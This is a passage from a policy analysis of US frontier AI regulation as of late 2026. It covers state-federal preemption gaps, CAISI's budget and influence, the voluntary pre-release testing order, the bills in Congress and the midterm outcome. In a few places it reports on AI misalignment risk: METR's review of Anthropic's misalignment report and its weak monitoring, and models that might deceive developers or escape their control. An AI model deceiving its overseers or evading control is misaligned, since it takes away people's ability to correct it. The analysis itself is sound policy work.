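The gap might matter little for frameworks, since most leading developers would probably leave their existing ones online. But a developer that fell behind a competitor in the summer of 2027 could drop an expensive safety test from its framework, or ignore the framework, without breaking a frontier safety law.

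The gap in incident reporting is shorter but more worrying. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital in May 2027 and a patient died, the developer would have to tell the police within 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries were imminent. But it might not have to tell any state or federal office responsible for AI safety, because the states would have lost their reporting rules and the federal system might not exist yet.

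The gaps could also last longer than the table suggests. The duty to publish a framework starts after a year even if the Under Secretary has not written the minimum requirements, but developers cannot use the reporting system until it exists. Section 9 does not return any power to the states if federal officials miss a deadline.

If "new" meant only obligations that states imposed after the federal law, existing state laws would stay in force and most of these gaps would disappear. Rather than rely on a court to choose that reading, Congress could add a sentence to section 9 that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

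## Federal and state expertise compared

Thierer is right that state officials lack the specialists and classified intelligence needed to test frontier models. The federal government has both. But its main testing office, CAISI, is small and has no power over developers, and in 2026 the White House made major decisions about AI models largely without it.

### CAISI's staff, money and influence

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the institute's conversion into CAISI in 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though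 earlier bills use the old name.

No statute defines the office's duties, and no developer or federal agency has to follow its advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the office's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A loan from a federal technology fund adds $10 million over two years, so the think tank IFP puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff, and its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million, judging by comparisons in Transformer and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

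Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill to write the office into law would authorise only $20 million, because a House rule caps such bills at a level set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June. Bullock told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better". The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department far more to do, including licensing IVOs.

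CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why.

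In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause had at least one exception. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the story appeared. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, pointing out that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws.

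The pause also hurts the states. A state attorney general who suspects that a developer has misled the public about a model's dangers needs technical evidence. A published CAISI report could provide some of it, partly making up for the state's lack of testers.

CAISI has less control over classified work than Thierer's argument suggests. NIST assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations, which focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies. Since June, a different agency has been responsible for classified tests of models' hacking ability.

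The office has also lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November, ABC News reports, the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention.

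More attention would help, because CAISI had little influence on the year's most important decision about a model. On 12 June the government blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer its results had little effect on a dispute among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, was the contact for Amazon's concerns about Anthropic's safety.

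A president may have good reasons to overrule technical staff, but the case for federal expertise is weaker if officials make such decisions without giving much weight to the staff's findings.

### How voluntary testing works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of models before release. It has three steps:

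1. A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability and a classified threshold.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

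The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January.

The order requires tests only of hacking ability. It doesn't require officials to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control, though the state laws treat both as catastrophic risks. CAISI can examine biological risks under its separate agreements.

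Officials finished the detailed framework for the review in August and kept it private. The order did not classify it, but a White House official said the administration had no duty to "broadcast" unclassified material, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than one office, would review each model. Developers would have to keep the model in a secure environment during the review and log who used it.

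The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied, whereas it can withdraw a closed model. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The exclusion matters less while the most capable models are closed.

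OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House briefing on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that they agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both accounts could be true if the companies agreed in private.

On 1 September, the legal group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the review, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

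### What happens after a bad test

The order gives nobody the power to stop a release, and it explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the NSA found that a model could break into hospital networks, the developer could still release it on schedule without violating the order.

In practice, a developer would have reason to hesitate. The government imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable ten days after Trump signed the order, and Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Officials therefore have some influence over companies that take part in a voluntary review. But a developer cannot easily predict which test results would lead officials to intervene, or what it would have to fix. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, officials would at least have to make a written finding, and the developer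 could go to court.

### What the states ask of their officials

The state frontier laws require much less technical judgement from officials than a testing programme does.

| Office | Its work on frontier models | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests and guidance | Nothing, except under voluntary agreements |
| NSA | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nothing |
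| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and publishes annual summaries | Incident reports and, from large developers, confidential risk summaries |
| AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Receives reports, registers large developers and can propose further reporting rules | The same, plus registration |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Receives reports and decides whether federal standards match the state's | The same, plus registration and, from 2028, outside audits |

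These state offices are not ready to assess models themselves. New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. California and Illinois gave the work to agencies that mainly prepare for disasters such as floods and fires. Such an agency can record that a model deceived its developer and alert other officials, but would need outside help to judge whether the developer's explanation was plausible.

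Much of the enforcement does not require expert help. A lawyer can establish that a developer published no framework, missed a 72-hour deadline or skipped a test it had promised to run. A case would be harder if the developer ran the test badly and then declared the model safe. Illinois could eventually use its auditors' reports and New York its new enforcement unit, but California's attorney general would probably have to hire expert witnesses.

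The states do have two advantages over CAISI. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices should depend less on annual budget decisions. Voters in all three states also elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so a governor could not simply dismiss an attorney general for bringing a case against a developer. The White House, by contrast, removed CAISI's director within days.

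### The experts who replaced SB 1047

Three academics led the expert group that Newsom promised when he vetoed SB 1047: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

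The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not endorse a particular bill. It argued that developers know far more about their models than the public does, and that lawmakers should require enough disclosure for outsiders to check the companies' claims. It also proposed that independent experts test models for safety problems and vulnerabilities, as CSIS notes. SB 53 adopted some of the report's main recommendations in full and others only partly.

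| Recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices and tests | Adopted it, through published frameworks and transparency reports |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted it for employees responsible for safety |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Adopted it, but most thefts of weights count only if someone dies or is injured |
| Have outside experts evaluate models, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action | Required developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators, and gave researchers no new protection |
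| Base thresholds on more than one measure and keep them up to date | Combined computing with revenue, but left changes to the legislature |

The group influenced the law. Wiener added the transparency duties to his bill within weeks of the report, and Newsom, who had rejected the earlier bill, signed this one. The experts gave both men a respected basis for a compromise.

Experts had less influence where companies objected. They supported mandatory outside evaluation, but lawmakers dropped it from SB 53 before the final vote in 2025, after companies lobbied against it. The experts' support may still have made later laws on audits and independent verification easier to pass.

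The experts also did not solve the problem Newsom had raised about small but dangerous models. The report recommended combining computing power with other measures, but SB 53 still excludes any model below the computing threshold. The revenue test narrows the group of developers with the heaviest duties and does not extend the law to smaller models.

The report came about nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 three months after that. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after the veto. SB 1047's first duties would have applied a year earlier. The White House produced its testing framework in about 60 days, but only a small group can read it, and no company has to follow it.

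California's experience shows that a state can write competent rules without employing many AI specialists, because it can borrow them from universities for a few months. But a testing programme needs permanent staff, secure computers and continuing access to developers, because new models arrive all the time. The federal government has a large potential advantage in testing, but Congress has to fund the work.

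### What outside evaluators can check

Private evaluators could do some of the work for both levels of government. On 20 October 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

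METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is correct, the conclusion that the risk is low could become outdated as soon as a more capable model arrives.

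METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a problem for Wiener's defence of SB 53, which relies on the public and experts to grade what companies publish. A careful expert who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

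The review shows that an outside organisation can find important weaknesses even when it agrees with a developer's overall conclusion. But no American law required Anthropic to let METR see the withheld examples, and METR could not make the company change anything. A developer with worse evidence could refuse such a review. Illinois's audits will fix only part of this, because they mainly check compliance. METR examined whether the evidence supports the claim of safety, which is closer to what an IVO would examine under the FRONTIER Act.

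According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported privately. The British findings show that a government institute with no direct power to regulate can find serious flaws if it has enough money and staff.

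Private and foreign evaluators cannot easily replace the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons. A 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would combine government and independent expertise. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks. This would use the government's knowledge much more fully than the present system does, but it would need a new law and many more specialists.

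### How far goodwill can be trusted

The companies have cooperated voluntarily for longer than critics might have expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their testing agreements with the federal government under two presidents, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Developers benefit when testing reveals a flaw before criminals find it, and they also benefit from good relations with officials who can restrict their exports.

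Those reasons are weakest when a test matters most, because a company that had spent heavily on a model and feared a rival's release would have a strong motive to withhold it or submit it too late for officials to act on the results. Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May, although it attended the August briefing.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that added promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), no court could enforce these standards. Six weeks later, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

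Federal testing also depends on each administration's support. In early 2025, CAISI's predecessor expected mass dismissals because most of its staff were still on probation. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that congressional resistance and industry support helped save it. The same administration later expanded CAISI's testing agreements, then restricted its publications. A future president could reverse either decision, or revoke the June order, without asking Congress.

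Some safety groups want Congress to make the review compulsory. Brendan Steinhauser and Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for this when Trump signed the order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A statute could also protect CAISI's director from sudden dismissal, require it to publish its findings with secret details removed, and give it a larger budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith". The same argument applies equally to secret government tests and companies' own reports.

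State law can already make some voluntary testing binding, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to give CAISI every new frontier model for testing 30 days before release, failing to do so would violate California law. The state attorney general could bring a case without knowing how to test the model or seeing any classified results. But the developer could avoid the duty by leaving the promise out of its framework, or by revising the framework before the next release.

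## Whether Congress will pass a law

Only Congress can require testing nationwide or replace the state frontier laws, and so far it has done neither. In 2025 Republicans controlled both houses but twice failed to override state AI laws. In 2026 members of both parties offered federal duties as part of a deal, but no frontier safety bill became law.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending measures that passed the House in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but the Senate can pass a budget package like this one by a simple majority if each part affects federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on either, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on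 federal broadband money.

That solved the procedural problem, but several Republicans still objected. At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on children's safety and on the copying of people's voices and likenesses. Exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies an obvious way to challenge them. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

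Early on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. By then the moratorium's supporters had lost, and few of them wanted to be on record defending it.

In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* by Quinlan (2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. They hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and can carry measures that would fail alone. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that Republicans were still looking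 for other places. President Trump signed his executive order nine days later.

### What the executive order has produced

The order uses lawsuits and federal money to discourage the state laws that Congress had declined to override, and it asks for a bill to override them.

| Part of the order | Instruction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy | The Justice Department joined a suit against a Colorado law and supported one against a Minnesota law |
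| List of state laws | Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws by 11 March | The department missed the deadline |
| Federal funds | Withhold some broadband money from states with onerous laws, and consider conditions on other grants | Virginia legislators held back on AI bills |
| Legislative recommendation | Draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions | The White House published its framework in March, and Congress has not enacted it |

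The Justice Department memo that created the task force gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the president's policy. The first ground for a challenge that the memo lists is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, the argument that *Ross* weakened.

In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order had singled out for criticism. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes the assistant attorney general, Harmeet Dhillon, objecting to laws that put "woke DEI ideology" into AI products. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains one of the department's arguments, that the law's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity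 or redress past discrimination authorises unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. This argument would not work against SB 53, which draws no distinctions between groups of people.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Legislators then repealed the law, but a new federal proposal in July again used it as an example of bad state regulation, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The suit may have sped up the repeal, but Colorado's governor and attorney general had already criticised the law.

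The Minnesota case has produced a narrow ruling. The state banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images of people from ordinary ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Because the judge's decision was based largely on xAI's delay, it offers little guidance on how a court would treat a prompt challenge to another state's law.

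Neither case concerns a frontier safety law, and there appears to be no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so the task force has had ample time to sue. Its lawyers may share Bullock's view that a suit would probably fail. They may also see little point in challenging laws that leading developers have endorsed.

The threat to federal funds has had more effect than the lawsuits. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that it influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI legislation, and Missouri legislators faced similar pressure. The Commerce Department's failure to produce its list by the deadline may have helped the administration for a time. Cautious legislators had to guess which bills would cost their states money, and the states had no specific decision to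 challenge in court.

But states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

The order directed the president's advisers not to propose preempting state laws on children's safety, data-centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. It made no exception for frontier safety. The March framework followed the same pattern. Senator Blackburn had by then released her own wide-ranging text, which MultiState describes as the first legislative language for a federal AI framework. It covered children's safety, the liability of online platforms and intellectual property, and it faced significant political obstacles in both houses.

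### Opposition to the 2026 drafts

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with duties for frontier developers. The Washington Examiner called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups.

These groups wanted different changes. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had begun running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed its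 preemption clause. Weakening the audits to satisfy NetChoice would have given Steinhauser even less reason to accept preemption.

The July bill kept the audits and narrowed the preemption. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* by Hashim and Irwin (2026), published in October by the newsletter Transformer, reports that many House Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because of its preemption clause. Representatives Beyer and Jacobs both said they disliked it for that reason, and began preparing their own legislation. Party leaders also resented that Trahan had bypassed them. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed part of the July bill.

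Some Democrats feared that Republicans would force a bill through between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Candidates included the FRONTIER Act and a bill that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was reportedly negotiating with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In October, Hashim and Irwin described those talks as a long way from a deal and predicted that none of the pending bills would pass in 2026. With less than a month left, neither bill has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

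In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fast-tracking normally requires every senator's consent, so a single objection can block it, and it is unclear how the bills would have fared in a full vote.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They take control of both houses in January. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto anything they pass. If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, they will need the following Republican support:

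| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The votes of four Republican senators could therefore be enough to send a bill to the president, but overriding his veto would take a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate. A bill that Trump opposes has little chance of becoming law unless his party turns against him on AI.

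The election ended the prospect of another moratorium. The morning after the vote, Rijo (2026) judged in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state laws on AI and privacy. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an op-ed published on 1 December, Trahan (2026) writes that the duties in the FRONTIER Act had once seemed the best that Democrats could get from a Republican Congress, but are now "table stakes".

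She also reads the results as a mandate, citing exit polls on AI and data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called these a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but these votes are better evidence of where people want data centres than of whether they want audits of frontier models. Transformer's editor, Hashim (2026), thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published on 4 November).

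Members of Congress may care more about the money. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million by Gage's count: $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from their opponents. Two of the opposing groups targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Leading the Future, the network funded by a16z's founders and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim. He expects this to make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. Some of these candidates might have lost anyway in such a strong year for Democrats, but a member deciding whether to support a safety bill has seen no recent example of the industry's money winning a close race.

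### Investigations do not need a signature

The new majorities can investigate without the president's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January, with hearings, document requests and subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote on election night that Congress would issue a great many subpoenas.

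WilmerHale expects Democrats to ask how CAISI's mission has changed since the government renamed it twice, and whether changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. Developers will probably face questions about how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and about their financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

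An investigation could reveal whether voluntary testing has influenced any decisions, which would help Congress write a better law, but it can't require a developer to run a test or delay a release. It might also discourage companies from making voluntary commitments. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and state officials. A company that follows this advice may keep its promises more faithfully or make fewer of them.

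### Which committee would write the bill

Several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI legislation. Senator Cantwell will chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so her framework has a better chance of shaping a Senate bill than its lack of detail would suggest. In the House, the Science Committee has already advanced a bill on CAISI, while Energy and Commerce has a strong claim to jurisdiction over rules for AI companies. Proposals on developers' liability would normally involve the judiciary committees as well.

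Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI to bring this work together. A single committee could hire specialist staff and consider safety, liability and jobs as parts of one bill. But the existing chairs would have to give up some control over a subject that many politicians now want to lead on. A select committee also usually can't send a bill to the full chamber unless the chamber gives it that power. Setting one up could easily take longer than amending an existing bill, so it would speed up legislation only if the chairs were otherwise likely to spend the spring fighting over jurisdiction.

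### The prospects of each bill

In the first week of December, Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy turned their SAFE AI outline into a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counts these two and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

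| Proposal | Position in early December | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Lapses in January | Most of the objections come from Democrats, who will control both houses |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Revision announced | Republicans who supported the original lose the uniform standard they wanted |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Maloy | Needs Republican senators and the president |
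| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Schiff | Requires government approval before a release |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline from October | Doesn't discuss preemption, which Republicans want |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Reported negotiations | Thune will no longer lead a majority |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Far stricter than most members support |

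The MONITOR Act is the most demanding of the three serious bills because it would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff can use that comparison to argue for the bill, since officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 even though no statute required their approval. But a president who can intervene informally may not want a law that sets rules for when he does so, and a company that dislikes the present arrangement may still prefer it to a permanent licensing requirement.

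Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three, and probably the easiest for Republicans to accept. It would let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. The White House helped defeat Utah's own frontier bill, so Maloy can defend the act to conservatives as a protection for the state. But the support of one House Republican is still far short of the four senators needed.

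### Forecasts

Hashim made the boldest forecast. The day after the election, he predicted that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He argued that Trump might sign it because the election defeat could lead him to replace his advisers, and because AI companies would soften their opposition knowing that a Democrat might become president in 2029. He acknowledged that nothing was certain with Trump, and he gave no probability.

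Others expect less. Londono thinks the threat of a veto will push Congress towards a light law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written in December, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Both could be true if Congress sets a minimum standard that states can exceed.

Hashim is probably right that a frontier law has become more likely, but his timetable looks too short. When he wrote, the bills he expected to succeed did not yet exist in full. The new chairs must still take over their committees, choose among several texts and find Republican votes. The president has also given contradictory signals. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and later that month he signed a safety accord with the companies. His Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the director of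 national intelligence, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

If the developers meet that deadline, they will have less reason to oppose a statute that requires audits. But the White House could then argue that the audits make a statute unnecessary.

### The bargain each side would need

Democrats want binding duties and have little reason to give up state laws to get them. Republicans who favour a national standard want preemption, and they can rely on the president's veto. When Cantwell published her framework, Thierer replied that there would be "no compromise" unless she got serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models.

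His demand is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium because it covers only frontier models, which Democrats want to place under federal duties. The two sides could therefore agree to replace state laws on frontier models with federal rules. Bullock and Anthropic would both accept that trade if the federal rules were strong enough.

Democrats such as Jacobs would need considerably better terms than those of the July bill. They would probably want no gap between state and federal duties, and an expiry date on preemption. In return, Republicans would want a guarantee that California could not add a licence of its own the following year. The president would also need a reason to sign, and he has asked for a single national standard since November 2025.

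The companies are under more time pressure than the Democrats. If Congress does nothing in 2027, the state laws will remain, and California may well make its own stricter. But Democrats would also lose something by waiting for a new president. Trahan warns that the risks "are not waiting for the next election", and states cannot supply the classified knowledge that some tests require.

The clearest sign that a deal was near would be Trump saying he would sign a particular bill. Four Republican senators sponsoring the same text as Cantwell would be almost as strong a sign. A published preemption clause listing the state duties it would replace and the date each would end would also suggest that negotiators were working on the hardest issues, as would OpenAI endorsing a bill that left some state frontier rules in place. Hearings and new outlines are much weaker evidence, because the new Congress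 will produce plenty of both whether or not a deal is near.

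## What delay leaves unregulated

Even a quick deal in Congress would take months to produce binding rules, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Developments since 2024 suggest how much can change while legislators negotiate.

### From the veto to the end of 2026

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed state regulation by about 12 months. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto, but SB 1047 would have applied only from January 2025, about three months after the veto. More than 26 months after the veto, there is still no federal statute.

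METR, the testing organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which helps show what models could do at each date. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

| Date | Frontier safety law in force | Time horizon of a leading public model |
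|---|---|---|
| September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | None | Roughly 20 minutes (estimate) |
| March 2025 | None | About 1 hour |
| August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53 | None | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| January 2026, when SB 53 took effect | California's | 4 hours 50 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| November 2026 | California's | Up to 27 hours |

The figures for March 2025 and November 2026 come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The GPT-5 figure is METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The 2024 estimate is calculated back from the March 2025 figure, assuming that the time horizon doubled every four months, which was the rate on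 METR's original chart according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The last figure is not strictly comparable with the others because METR has since added much longer tasks.

SB 1047 would have applied in 2025, when no frontier law was in effect. That year, the time horizon grew from less than an hour to nearly five hours. It has grown more than fivefold since SB 53 took effect, while developers' duties under that law have stayed the same.

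### Another year and a half

Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Congress could easily take another year to pass a statute, and the FRONTIER Act would then give officials 180 days to write its main rules. If the doubling continued at the same rate, the time horizon would grow about 32-fold over those 18 months.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
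|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days for rulemaking | 1.6 | 3 times | 84 hours, or about two working weeks |
| A year for a statute, then 180 days for rulemaking | 5 | About 30 times | 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work |
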